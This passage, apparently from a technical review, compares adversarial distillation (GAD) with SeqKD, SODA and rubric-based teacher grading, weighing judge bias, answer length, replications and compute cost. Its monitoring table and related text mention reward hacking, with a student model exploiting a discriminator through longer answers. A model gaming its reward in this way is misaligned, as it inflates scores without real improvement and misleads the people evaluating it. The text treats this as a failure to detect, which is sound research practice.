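Their test of different exponents makes this explanation less convincing. An exponent of 1 leaves the scores unchanged, so only the penalty has an effect, and the result is 47.52. An exponent of 1.2 gives 50.20, and the results barely change from there up to 1.6. But in the worked update, an exponent of 1.2 would only raise the top advantage from 1.34 to 1.37 and lower the next from 0.45 to 0.37. Such a small change seems unlikely to add 2.7 points, so the 47.52 may come from an unlucky run.

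Cui and colleagues' repeated tests don't rule this out. They had the judge score the same answers with five random seeds, and the results varied by only a few hundredths of a point. This shows the judge is consistent, but doesn't measure how much the student would vary if they trained it again. GRGC's overall advantage is more convincing than any single entry in the table because it recurs across students, teachers and test sets.

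In the table, a second adversarial pass with both parts of GRGC added 0.08 points for the larger student and 0.34 for the smaller one. Ordinary GAD gained almost exactly as much. So someone short of computing time could reasonably stop after one pass.

Leaving collapsed groups out of the student's update would be simpler than GRGC, but Cui and colleagues don't compare the two. The pool and GRGC should be compatible, since one changes which comparisons the discriminator learns from and the other changes how it spaces the scores. Neither team reports trying them together.

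### When the discriminator separates the models too easily

If the student starts far from the teacher, the discriminator may soon tell them apart almost perfectly while its scores barely distinguish one student answer from another. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* offers this as a plausible explanation for GAD's small gains in mathematics. The same thing can happen if all the teacher's answers share a feature that all the student's answers lack.

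To give useful feedback, the discriminator must still be able to distinguish the student's better answers from its worse ones. It probably can't if its accuracy is close to 100% and its scores within each group of answers are nearly equal. High accuracy alone isn't a reliable warning, since a student well behind its teacher should be easy to recognise.

Editing an answer and scoring it again can reveal a giveaway. In the earlier example, adding the teacher's usual offer of further help to a student's answer should barely change its quality. If the score jumps by several points, the discriminator is relying heavily on the offer. A longer warm-up may then help. Another option is to remove the offer from both models' answers before scoring. The discriminator would then have to use other differences, but the student could no longer learn from its scores when to make the offer.

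One can check whether the discriminator has memorised individual teacher answers by measuring its accuracy on held-out prompts and teacher answers. If it scores 99% on the training prompts and 85% on new ones, it has probably memorised some answers. More prompts or fewer passes over them would then help more than a longer warm-up.

### What to monitor

Since a rising average score doesn't show progress, these readings are more useful:

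| Reading | Probable meaning | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The student's answers grow much longer than the teacher's | The student is exploiting length | Return to an earlier checkpoint and check that the discriminator trains on the long answers |
| An independent judge's scores fall | Reward hacking, possibly at normal length | Return to an earlier checkpoint and read samples |
| Accuracy on fresh answers swings widely or drops below 50% | The discriminator isn't keeping up with the student | Mix in recent comparisons |
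| Accuracy settles near 50% | The student matches the teacher, or the discriminator has stopped working | Compare student and teacher with an independent judge |
| Accuracy is near 100% on training prompts but much lower on new ones | The discriminator has memorised teacher answers | Use more prompts or fewer passes |
| Accuracy is near 100% on new prompts too, and scores within groups are close | The student is still far from the teacher, or the discriminator is relying on a giveaway | Extend the warm-up, and edit answers to look for a giveaway |
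| Many groups have a small spread compared with all scores | The student is learning partly from noise | Add a spacing penalty, or leave those groups out |

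## Measuring the gain over plain fine-tuning

Chi and colleagues report that GAD beat SeqKD for all five students on all four test sets, usually by one to two points. GPT-4o scored the answers, so what a point means depends on how GPT-4o grades.

### From marks to a score

For each test prompt, GPT-4o first writes an answer of its own, the *reference*. It then reads the student's answer and the reference together and gives each a mark from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. If the student's answer gets $S$ and the reference gets $R$, the score for that prompt is

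$$100\times\frac{S}{S+R},$$

a formula that Ma and colleagues and Cui and colleagues spell out in their reruns. Equal marks give 50, and the reported figure is the average over all prompts.

The formula squeezes differences in marks into a narrow range of scores. When the reference answer has 8 marks out of ten, a student's answer scores 46.7 with 7 marks, 50 with 8 and 52.9 with 9. One mark therefore corresponds to about three points, and a gain of 1.5 points to about half a mark.

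That can still change how often the student wins. Cui and colleagues report a win rate, the share of prompts on which the student's answer gets a strictly higher mark than the reference. In one experiment, with ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0 as the teacher and a 3-billion-parameter Llama student, GAD scored only 0.9 points above SeqKD on the Dolly test set, but its win rate was 46.0%, compared with 9.4% for SeqKD. Ties probably explain why the win rates differ so much more than the scores. If a third of the prompts go from a tie to a one-mark win, the average score rises by only about a point.

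GPT-4o's reference answers can be wrong. If it had answered 360 km to the earlier train question, it might well mark down a student that wrote the correct 320. It may also favour answers in its own style, since it wrote the references. The marking instructions tell it not to let the order of the two answers affect its judgement, but Chi and colleagues don't report checking this by having each pair judged in both orders. These faults matter less when two methods are scored by the same judge, unless one method moves the student towards something the judge favours.

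### Five students, four test sets

The LMSYS test prompts come from the same collection of chatbot conversations as the training prompts. The other three sets test whether the gains carry over to different material. Dolly consists of instructions written by people, SelfInst of 252 tasks that users might plausibly set, and Vicuna of 80 open-ended questions. Each cell gives the student's score before distillation, after SeqKD and after GAD:

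| Student | LMSYS | Dolly | SelfInst | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 / 47.5 / 48.9 | 45.1 / 44.8 / 46.7 | 45.6 / 45.7 / 47.7 | 47.3 / 48.0 / 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 / 49.2 / 50.8 | 47.6 / 47.2 / 48.5 | 48.3 / 48.3 / 50.1 | 49.1 / 49.5 / 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 / 50.6 / 52.1 | 49.1 / 48.2 / 50.4 | 49.4 / 49.4 / 51.1 | 50.0 / 49.7 / 51.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 / 47.6 / 48.1 | 45.8 / 47.0 / 48.5 | 47.0 / 47.1 / 49.1 | 46.9 / 48.1 / 48.9 |
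| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 / 49.7 / 50.3 | 46.6 / 47.7 / 48.8 | 48.4 / 48.7 / 49.5 | 47.9 / 48.7 / 50.2 |
| GPT-5-Chat (teacher) | 51.7 | 49.8 | 49.7 | 49.9 |

On LMSYS, GAD's gain over SeqKD was 1.4, 1.6 and 1.5 points for the three Qwen students, from smallest to largest, but only 0.5 and 0.6 points for the two Llama students. The Llama students had already gained about three points from SeqKD, which may have left less room for GAD to improve them.

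Chi and colleagues point out that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student trained with GAD roughly matches the 7-billion-parameter one trained with SeqKD (48.9 against 49.2). The match is less impressive than the difference in size suggests, because SeqKD had barely improved the larger student, which scored 48.7 before any distillation.

SeqKD does poorly outside LMSYS. On Dolly, all three Qwen students scored lower after SeqKD than before it, and the largest also scored lower on Vicuna. GAD improved every student on every set, and beat SeqKD by 0.8 to 2.2 points on the three sets not used for training. Chi and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning generalising better than supervised fine-tuning. That's a reasonable explanation, but answer length may also affect the scores, since the two methods produce answers of very different lengths.

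The paper gives one score per cell, with no repeated training runs and no confidence intervals. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. If the two methods were equally good, GAD would score higher for all five students about 3% of the time. Counting all twenty comparisons separately would exaggerate the evidence, because the four scores in each row come from the same trained student. The size of any single difference is much less certain, especially on Vicuna, which has only 80 questions.

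Chi and colleagues also asked people to compare answers to the LMSYS test prompts. For three of the students, they compared GAD with the untrained student and with SeqKD, which makes six pairings. In almost all of them, GAD won more than 50% of the time and lost less than 30%, which means it won at least five of every eight comparisons that weren't ties. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that the judge's preference isn't just a quirk of GPT-4o. But the paper doesn't report how many people took part or how often they agreed, and none of the pairings includes the teacher.

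### Has the largest student caught up with GPT-5-Chat?

Chi and colleagues call the 14-billion-parameter student "comparable" to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, because the student scored 52.1 on LMSYS and the teacher scored 51.7. The student had scored 50.0 before training, only 1.7 points below the teacher. If the references typically get 8 marks, that gap is the difference between 8.0 and about 8.6 marks.

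Before learning anything from GPT-5-Chat, Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0 on Vicuna, against 49.9 for GPT-5-Chat. This is probably because these prompts and this judge can't distinguish between two competent models, not because the student was already as good as GPT-5-Chat. Many chatbot requests are easy enough for both models, and the judge, GPT-4o, is older than GPT-5-Chat, so it may miss some of what makes the newer model's answers better.

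After GAD, the student scored above its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on all four sets, by 0.4 to 1.7 points. A perfect copy would only match the teacher's score, so closer resemblance alone can't explain the excess. The cause could be a real improvement, a feature the judge scores highly, or luck.

A different judge can make the remaining distance look much larger. Cui and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student and had two models judge its answers to the LMSYS prompts:

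| Judge | Untrained | SeqKD | GAD | GPT-5-Chat | Share of the gap closed by GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45.8 | 47.1 | 48.4 | 51.2 | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.8 | 55.7 | 56.4 | 66.1 | 15% |

By the first judge's scores, GAD closes half the gap between the student and the teacher. By those of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, it closes about a seventh. Nobody has published the same check for the 14-billion-parameter student, but the claim of parity needs testing with more than one judge.

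The choice of checkpoint also favours the student in this comparison. From roughly 48 checkpoints, Chi and colleagues reported the one that GPT-4o scored highest among those of acceptable length. They don't define "acceptable" or mention a separate set of prompts for choosing it.

If they chose the checkpoint by its score on the test prompts, the reported score is partly luck. Suppose chance shifts each checkpoint's score with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The best of ten equally good checkpoints would then look almost half a point better than it is. The student's lead over GPT-5-Chat on LMSYS is less than half a point, and GPT-5-Chat had only one version, so its score wasn't inflated in this way. The comparison with SeqKD is less biased, since they selected SeqKD's checkpoints the same way.

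*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* uses a cleaner procedure, choosing the checkpoint on held-out training data rather than on the benchmarks.

### Longer answers

Chi and colleagues attribute the extra length of GAD's answers to the student's original habits. These are the average lengths in tokens for the 14-billion-parameter student:

| | LMSYS | Dolly | SelfInst | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
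| GPT-5-Chat | 329 | 149 | 189 | 379 |
| Untrained student | 322 | 202 | 252 | 475 |
| SeqKD | 319 | 151 | 200 | 403 |
| GAD | 439 | 263 | 284 | 500 |

As with the 7-billion-parameter student, that explanation fits the Vicuna results better than the LMSYS results. SeqKD brought the student's responses within about 6% of the teacher's length on every set. If the aim is to write like GPT-5-Chat, SeqKD did better on length.

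Length matters because the judge is instructed to reward "level of detail". This problem is well known from other evaluations. The AlpacaEval leaderboard, which also uses a judging model, added a correction for length in 2024. Chi and colleagues publish the lengths but don't correct the scores for them.

The paper's own figures give some reason to suspect that the judge rewards longer answers. On LMSYS, GAD's answers were 29% to 38% longer than SeqKD's for the Qwen students, which gained about 1.5 points, and 13% and 23% longer for the Llama students, which gained about half a point. Across all twenty combinations of student and test set, the correlation between extra length and extra score is about 0.5. SeqKD's bad results on Dolly fit the same explanation, since a judge that rewards detail would penalise a student for faithfully copying a concise teacher. SeqKD shortened the Qwen students'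 answers there by 25% to 31%, bringing them closer to the teacher's brief style, and their scores fell.

However, length can't explain the whole gain. On Vicuna, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's answers averaged 521 tokens before distillation and 518 after GAD, yet its score rose from 47.3 to 49.4. So GAD improved something other than length, at least by the judge's scoring. Results for GRGC, the modified version of GAD that spreads out the discriminator's scores, suggest the same. Its answers were about as long as the teacher's, and Cui and colleagues found that both their judging model and ten volunteers preferred it to ordinary GAD.

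SeqKD's answers were shorter than GAD's in all twenty combinations, so some of GAD's gain over SeqKD is probably due to length. The published averages aren't enough to work out how much. The human evaluation has the same problem, because people may also prefer fuller answers, and the GAD answers they read were probably longer than SeqKD's.

Another measurement in the paper has the same problem. Chi and colleagues counted how many short word sequences the 14-billion-parameter students' answers shared with the teacher's. The student trained with SeqKD shared more than the one trained with GAD but got a lower GPT-4o score. They conclude that the SeqKD student memorises local wording, while the GAD student learns the teacher's overall style.

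They measured the overlap with an F1 score, which balances the share of the student's sequences that match against the share of the teacher's that are matched. A student that writes 439 tokens where the teacher writes 329 can't score above about 0.86, even if it reproduces the teacher's entire answer. A student that writes 319 tokens can score up to 0.98. Some of GAD's lower overlap is therefore due to its length. The measurement also doesn't test style directly, so the second half of their conclusion depends on the judge's score.

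### What happened when others repeated the comparison

Two groups have since trained both SeqKD and GAD students from GPT-5-Chat's answers. The table gives GAD's average gain over SeqKD across the same four kinds of test set:

| Student | GPT-4o (Chi and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-72B (reruns) | Qwen3.5-27B (Ma and colleagues) | Gemma-3-27B (Ma and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 0.5 | – | – |
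| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.7 | 0.7 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.8 | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | – | −0.1 | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 0.5 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

In the second column, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter results are from Ma and colleagues and the smaller ones from Cui and colleagues. GAD beats plain fine-tuning in almost every comparison, so the direction of the original result has replicated fairly well. The size of the gain has replicated less well, since the rerun found less than half the original gain for the two 3-billion-parameter students.

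The reruns differ from the original experiments in several ways. Cui and colleagues gave GAD one adversarial pass through the data instead of two, though in their own test a second pass added less than 0.1 points for the larger Qwen student. Their student also always picked its most likely token when answering the test prompts, while Chi and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8. Both groups were promoting improvements on GAD, so neither had much reason to tune the original for its best performance.

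The measured gain depends heavily on which model judges the answers. Ma and colleagues had three models mark the same fixed answers, so differences between judges can't come from training. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, the gain over SeqKD is 1.9 points with Gemma as judge and 0.1 with Qwen3.5-27B, which gave SeqKD higher marks on Dolly and Vicuna. For the Llama student, Qwen3.5-27B's marks show the largest gain in the table. A judge that simply gave lower marks wouldn't produce that pattern, so the judges' marks seem to depend on different qualities of the answers.

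It isn't clear which family of students benefits more from GAD. In the original experiments, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student gained more than the 8-billion-parameter Llama student, but Ma and colleagues found the opposite with two of their three judges. They reran GAD and their own method with stored comparisons using different random seeds, but they didn't rerun SeqKD, so the repeated runs don't settle the question.

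The smallest student, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, is the clearest exception. Cui and colleagues found that it scored lower with GAD than with SeqKD on LMSYS and SelfInst, and slightly higher on the other two sets. This may be because such a small model rarely writes an answer good enough for reinforcement learning to build on, but a half-point difference could also be chance.

GAD did somewhat better with Doubao-Seed-2.0 as the teacher. Cui and colleagues trained three students on its answers to the LMSYS prompts, and GAD's average gains over SeqKD were 0.8 to 1.3 points. They suggest that Doubao is harder to imitate because its answers are longer and more structured.

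The average score can rise while the win rate falls. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 0.8 points higher with GAD than with SeqKD, but it beat the reference on only 50.1% of prompts with GAD, compared with 54.7% with SeqKD. GAD may have improved the worst answers while producing fewer that were clearly better than the reference. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the student will be used.

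Baseten reports that its GAD student consistently beat the same student as it was after the warm-up alone, with GPT-4o grading answers for consistency, accuracy and relevance. The teacher, GPT-5.2, still scored higher. This shows that the adversarial phase helped, but it isn't the usual comparison with SeqKD, because the warm-up was only a short round of fine-tuning. A fair baseline would have continued fine-tuning until it stopped helping.

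Baseten also says its results appear comparable to the original ones for Qwen2.5-3B, though it describes a different way of grading answers. Baseten sells the computing service it used, so it had an interest in a successful replication. But it reports that answer lengths stayed stable during adversarial training, and if so, its student improved on the warm-up model without writing much longer answers.

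### Tests with checkable answers

A program can mark a maths answer without being influenced by its length or how confident it sounds. Cui and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student on the 500 problems of Math500 before and after training it on GPT-5-Chat's answers to the LMSYS prompts, only 3.4% of which involve maths. The student solved 232 problems before distillation, 199 after SeqKD, and 220 after GAD.

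GAD did much less damage than SeqKD here, but it still left the student worse at maths than before. On the LMSYS prompts, the judge scored the same student more than four points higher after GAD. A student's judge score can evidently rise while its accuracy at something else falls, and the judge score alone wouldn't reveal that loss.

With suitable training data, both methods can improve the student's maths. Cui and colleagues trained it on 30,000 problems with long worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. On Minerva Math, accuracy rose from 11.4% to 14.0% with SeqKD and 15.1% with GAD. On a set of 340 questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, accuracy was 43.5% before training, 43.8% with SeqKD and 45.6% with GAD, so GAD's lead over SeqKD was six questions.

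On the strict version of IFEval, the test of formal instructions, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student reached 68.4% accuracy with GAD and 66.9% with SeqKD. The 1.5-billion-parameter student did slightly worse with GAD (54.3% against 54.6%). These differences are as small as those in the judge scores and agree in direction with most of them.

*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* tests GAD on harder problems, with Qwen3-4B as the student and GPT-5.2 as the teacher. When the student answered without a separate reasoning phase, GAD raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, from 24.2% to 27.5%, or one more of the 30 problems solved per attempt. The largest gain was from 7.1% to 14.1%, on a November 2025 competition. Scores on science questions, medical questions and IFEval changed by less than half a point.

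When the student was allowed to reason first, it scored 70.4% on the AIME before GAD, which added 0.2 points. GAD raised its scores on the other benchmarks by 0.2 to 1.7 points. The paper doesn't include a student fine-tuned on GPT-5.2's answers, but it does report plain fine-tuning with a different teacher. That raised the average over four maths competitions by 1.7 points, while GAD with GPT-5.2 raised it by 3.8. Because the teachers differ, this comparison doesn't show whether GAD caused the larger gain.

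### What a convincing evaluation would contain

Researchers should first train SeqKD and GAD several times each. Suppose that retraining the same student shifts its average score with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. With three runs per method, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.33, which is small enough to confirm a gain of 1.7 points but not one of 0.5. Ten runs per method would reduce the standard error to 0.18. That many runs would take a lot of compute with a 14-billion-parameter student but would be practical with a small one. The researchers should choose checkpoints on separate prompts, using a rule fixed beforehand, and use the test prompts only once.

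The comparison also needs a separate control for answer length. One option is to prompt the SeqKD student for more detail until its answers are as long as the GAD student's, and see how much of the gap remains. Another is to compare only pairs of answers of about equal length. Either would take very little compute compared with the training and could use existing students.

The judges should come from several model families and see each pair of answers in both orders. At least one should be as capable as the teacher, or the test can't support a claim of parity. The prompts must be hard enough that the untrained student and the teacher score far apart. People should also compare the student's answers with the teacher's without knowing which is which. Every table of checkable tests should include the untrained student's score, since the Math500 result would have looked like a plain success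 without it.

Training GAD and SeqKD for the same number of passes through the data doesn't make the comparison fair, because GAD uses far more computation. SeqKD could be given the same amount of computation, to be used for a larger search over settings or, if the API budget allows, for fine-tuning on several teacher answers per prompt. This would also help answer the question, raised in *SODA* (2026), of whether a simpler approach could provide most of GAD's benefit.

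GAD trains the student to be indistinguishable from the teacher, but none of these tests measures that. Researchers could measure it by training a new discriminator from scratch on answers from the finished student and the teacher, then testing it on prompts that neither it nor the student had seen. If the discriminator were right 95% of the time for the SeqKD student and 70% for the GAD student, GAD would have made the student harder to tell from the teacher, regardless of how GPT-4o scored the answers. The researchers would need to repeat the test on answers of matched length, because the discriminator might otherwise rely on length alone.

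## Choosing between a discriminator and other sources of feedback

GAD takes far more compute than SeqKD because it trains a discriminator and generates millions of student answers. SODA replaces both with a single fixed set of student answers. Other methods keep generating new student answers but use the teacher to grade them, which means calling the API throughout training.

### Fixed pairs instead of a discriminator

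In SODA ("semi on-policy distillation with alignment"), the student answers every prompt once before any training. It then has three epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. Finally, one epoch of *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains it to prefer the teacher's answer to its own initial one.

DPO is a common way to train on human preferences without a separate scoring model. It takes an answer's score from the student itself: the logarithm of how much more likely the student has become to write that answer since the warm-up, multiplied by a constant $\beta$. If $p_S$ is the current student, $p_W$ the student after the warm-up, $y_T$ the teacher's answer and $y_0$ the untrained student's, the loss for one pair is

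$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_S(y_T\mid x)}{p_W(y_T\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_S(y_0\mid x)}{p_W(y_0\mid x)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss that GAD's discriminator uses, but with a different score. If the student has become twice as likely to write the teacher's answer and half as likely to write its own old answer, the score gap with SODA's $\beta$ of 0.1 is $0.1 \times \log 4 \approx 0.14$. The loss has fallen only from 0.69 to 0.63, so training keeps widening the gap.

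*SODA* reports scores for four of the five students in the original GAD experiments. They match or beat GAD's in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set, by 0.9 points on average. The exception is the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student on Dolly. Training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on eight H100s took about 4 hours with SODA and 40 with GAD. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost roughly $100 with SODA and $1,000 with GAD. SODA also used less memory per GPU, 36.6 GB instead of 50.4.

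The saving is easy to believe, since SODA trains one model and generates each student answer only once. The quality comparison is much weaker, because *SODA* copied GAD's scores from the original paper. It calls the two set-ups identical, but its students always picked their most likely token at test time, while GAD's original students sampled at a temperature of 0.8. It also had GPT-4o judge every pair in both orders, which Chi and colleagues don't report doing. Either difference could shift scores by a few tenths of a point. *SODA* doesn't report answer lengths either, so the method's lead could come partly from longer answers.

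The SeqKD scores are copied too. SODA's warm-up ran for three epochs, compared with one for GAD, and used a higher learning rate. Without a score for that warm-up alone, we can't tell how much of the gain came from DPO. The study also compares the internal activations of its own Llama student with those of a GAD-trained one, so a GAD model was apparently available, but it reports no new judge scores for that model.

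A better-controlled experiment varied the source of the rejected answers. On the chatbot prompts, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 49.2 with its own early answers, 48.0 with answers from an untrained Llama model, and 47.7 with deliberately bad answers from GPT-4o-mini. The Llama student scored 49.1 with its own early answers, 48.2 with Qwen's, and 46.9 with GPT-4o-mini's. A student apparently learns more when the rejected answers are its own, as one would expect, because DPO can't usefully discourage an answer the student would never write.

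SODA assumes that the teacher's answers are nearly always better than the untrained student's. *SODA* predicts that this assumption will fail for students of around 72 billion parameters or more. It may also fail for smaller students, because GPT-4o scored Qwen2.5-14B level with GPT-5-Chat on the Vicuna questions before any distillation. *SODA* lists Qwen2.5-14B among its students but reports no scores for it.

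### Why fresh student answers helped GAD and hurt SODA

In the original GAD experiments, a frozen discriminator soon led to reward hacking, so GAD needs the student's latest answers. *SODA*, by contrast, found that newer answers lowered the student's score. Replacing the rejected answers with new ones at step 100 lowered the Qwen student's score from 49.2 to 48.5 and the Llama student's from 49.1 to 48.1. Replacing them at step 200 lowered the scores to 47.8 and 47.4, respectively.

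GAD and DPO use the student's answers differently. GAD trains the discriminator on them, then uses it to rank the student's next answers and makes the student more likely to write the ones ranked best. DPO makes the student less likely to write a rejected answer, however good it is. As the student improves, more of its answers are as good as the teacher's, and DPO with fresh negatives makes those less likely too. *SODA* gives a similar explanation, that fresh answers weaken the training signal because they are no longer clearly inferior.

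The mathematics suggests a stronger reason. The derivation that gave the ideal discriminator score also applies here, because the loss has the same form. If the rejected answers come from a distribution $p_N$, the student that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

$$p_S(y\mid x)\;\propto\; p_W(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_T(y\mid x)}{p_N(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Take the earlier example in which the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and the untrained student 20%, and suppose that the warm-up has brought the student to 50%:

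| Share of A among the rejected answers | Ideal student's share of A, $\beta = 1$ | Ideal student's share of A, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (untrained student) | 94% | almost 100% |
| 50% (after the warm-up) | 80% | almost 100% |
| 80% (student that matches the teacher) | 50% | 50% |

If the student already matches the teacher, the teacher's answers and the rejected ones come from the same distribution, and the student can best lower the DPO loss by returning to the warm-up model. An ideal GAD discriminator would instead score A and B equally and leave the student unchanged. The two findings are therefore compatible, because fresh answers move DPO's target back towards the starting point but don't move GAD's.

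This explanation is theoretical, and it assumes that *SODA* left the reference model $p_W$ unchanged when it replaced the answers, which the paper doesn't specify. A direct test would be to update the reference model along with the answers and set $\beta$ to 1, which would make the teacher's distribution the ideal result.

The table also shows that SODA's objective is not to match the teacher. With the untrained student's answers as negatives and $\beta$ at 0.1, the ideal student always gives A, and only the short training keeps the actual student from doing the same. A judge may well favor this if A is the better answer, but it is a poor result for someone who wants a student that is hard to tell from the teacher.

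### Asking the teacher to mark the student's answers

An API won't return the teacher's probability for a student's answer, but the teacher can read the answer and grade it. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* compares three ways of grading, all with GPT-5.2 as the teacher and Qwen3-4B as the student. The simplest has the teacher give each answer one overall score. On-policy verbal distillation (OVD) has the teacher choose from a fixed set of verbal scores. The paper's own method, rubric-based on-policy distillation (ROPD), has the teacher write a list of criteria and check each answer against it.

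For each prompt, ROPD collects four answers from the teacher and eight from the student. The teacher reads all twelve and writes between 4 and 12 criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 5. Each criterion must describe something that the teacher's answers tend to get right and the student's tend to get wrong, and it mustn't require a particular method or final answer. The teacher then marks each criterion true or false for each student answer separately, without seeing the teacher's answers. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets, and GRPO uses it as it uses a discriminator's score in GAD.

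In one of the study's examples, the student has to find an $n$ for which $n^3+3n^2+2n+1$ is divisible by 2024. No such $n$ exists, because the first three terms factorise into three consecutive numbers, so their sum is even and the whole expression is odd. One student answer factorised correctly but didn't prove the general point. Another invented a derivation and guessed 337. The answers scored 17 and 5 out of 22 on the rubric, or 0.77 and 0.23, compared with 0.70 and 0.55 when each was given an overall mark.

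GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so the wider gap is not an advantage in itself, although the study treats it as one. It does help if the scores are noisy, because noise is more likely to reverse a gap of 0.15 than one of 0.54.

These are the average percentages of problems solved in four maths competitions:

| Source of reward | Student answers directly | Student reasons first |
|---|---|---|
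| None (untrained student) | 15.6 | 53.0 |
| GAD discriminator | 19.5 | 54.1 |
| OVD | 46.1 | 56.6 |
| Teacher's overall mark | 46.7 | 57.0 |
| Rubrics (ROPD) | 49.3 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5.2 (the teacher itself) | 62.3 | 62.3 |

The second column is a better guide than the first to what the student learned from the teacher. There, rubrics added 6.4 points and GAD added 1.1. GAD does far worse than the other methods in the first column, but much of the 30-point gain there probably comes from the student starting to write out working that it could already do. The untrained student scores 53.0 just by reasoning first, which is higher than any method achieves without a reasoning phase.

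Outside mathematics, the methods differ much less. On science questions, medical questions and IFEval, none of them changed the direct-answering student's score by more than 1.6 points. OVD and the overall mark each lowered its IFEval score by about a point, while GAD and ROPD left it almost unchanged.

It also isn't clear that ROPD works, as the study argues, by comparing teacher and student. When GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria from the prompt alone, without seeing any answers, the student still improved from 24.2% to 60.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 65.0% for the full method. So a strong model writing sensible criteria and checking them was enough for about 90% of the gain. Oddly, criteria based on the student's answers and a single teacher answer did much worse (47.1%) than criteria based on the student's answers alone (62.3%). Criteria based on only one teacher answer may have penalised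 other valid methods, or the run may have been unlucky.

### Does the discriminator saturate in mathematics?

The study tentatively attributes GAD's poor results in mathematics to the problem described earlier: the student may start so far from the teacher that the discriminator tells them apart too easily to rank the student's answers. The study doesn't measure this, but its results allow a rough check.

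GAD does only slightly better when the student starts closer to the teacher, which suggests that distance from the teacher isn't its main problem. Letting the student reason first cuts the gap to the teacher from 46.7 points to 9.3. GAD closed 8% of the gap without reasoning and 12% with it, while ROPD closed about 70% in both cases. This isn't decisive, because a student can be nearly as accurate as the teacher and still write in a way that is immediately distinguishable from the teacher's.

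The study also tried a Gemma student that started even lower, at 6.9%. GAD left it at 6.8%, and ROPD raised it only to 8.4%. These results fit the saturation account, but they also fit the simpler explanation that a student that rarely solves a problem has few good answers to reinforce.

Experiments outside language show that saturation can happen, and that avoiding it isn't enough. *On-Policy Adversarial Flow Distillation for Autoregressive Video Generation* (Luo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning rate of a discriminator that scores videos. At the highest rate, almost all the student's videos scored near the minimum, so the scores barely separated good ones from bad. At the lowest rates, the scores quickly rose to the maximum because the discriminator had fallen behind the student. The researchers tracked only the scores, so the test doesn't show how much video quality fell.

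In *TAD*'s robot experiments, training against a discriminator with 99.8% accuracy left the student's success rate at 25.4%, compared with 26.2% before training. Weakening the discriminator's training lowered its accuracy to 70–80%, but the student's success rate stayed at about 26%. The success rate rose to 68.8% in a run with a later version of the discriminator and a much higher learning rate for the student. These runs differed in several settings at once and involved robots rather than language models, but they suggest checking the student's own training before concluding that the discriminator is the problem.

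GAD's poor results in mathematics have two other possible explanations. GAD may have had too little training. Every method in the study got one pass through about 17,000 problems, so the student wrote some 136,000 answers, compared with 3.2 million in the original GAD runs. GPT-5.2 can also judge solutions from the start of training, whereas a discriminator first has to learn what to look for.

The discriminator may also be unable to check the mathematics. GPT-5.2 solves about 81% of the AIME problems, so it has a good chance of spotting a wrong solution. A discriminator that starts as a copy of a 4-billion-parameter student can learn what GPT-5.2's solutions look like much more easily than it can check whether a solution is correct. The best evidence for this explanation is that the overall mark raised the direct-answering student's score by 31 points, even though it reduces a whole answer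 to one number, as GAD does. A single number is evidently enough if the grader can recognise a correct solution.

Resemblance to a teacher can also be a poor guide to correctness, even when measured exactly. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* computed the probability that an open teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B, assigned to each of thousands of AIME answers. When a correct and an incorrect answer are picked at random from the untrained student's answers, the rubric score ranks the correct one higher 86% of the time, and the teacher's probability does so 66% of the time. For answers from students trained with rubrics, the figures are 90% and 35%, which means the teacher's probability tends to favour the wrong answers.

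Still, students trained on that teacher's probabilities improved from 15.6% to 32.8% on average, and an ideal GAD discriminator would supply the same signal. Although the teachers differ, GAD's 19.5% suggests that its discriminator fell well short of the ideal. Saturation may be part of the reason. One could check this during a maths run by measuring how far apart the discriminator's scores are within each group and how well they rank correct answers above wrong ones.

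### What continued queries cost

GAD and SODA need one stored teacher answer per prompt and can train without calling the API. Marking the student's answers requires calls during training, because those answers don't exist beforehand. With eight student answers per prompt, an overall mark or a verbal score takes eight calls. ROPD takes thirteen: four for the teacher's answers, one for the criteria and eight to check the student's answers. A developer could collect the four teacher answers in advance, but not make the other nine calls.

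The study puts ROPD's API bill at about $1,500 for a full run, or roughly 9 cents per problem. At that rate, two passes through GAD's 200,000 chatbot prompts would cost about $35,000, although chatbot answers should cost less to mark because they are shorter than maths solutions. The GPU time for GAD's largest student costs about $1,440 at the GPU price used earlier. The marks seem worth their price for a few thousand hard problems but not for a general chatbot, especially as the gains outside mathematics are small.

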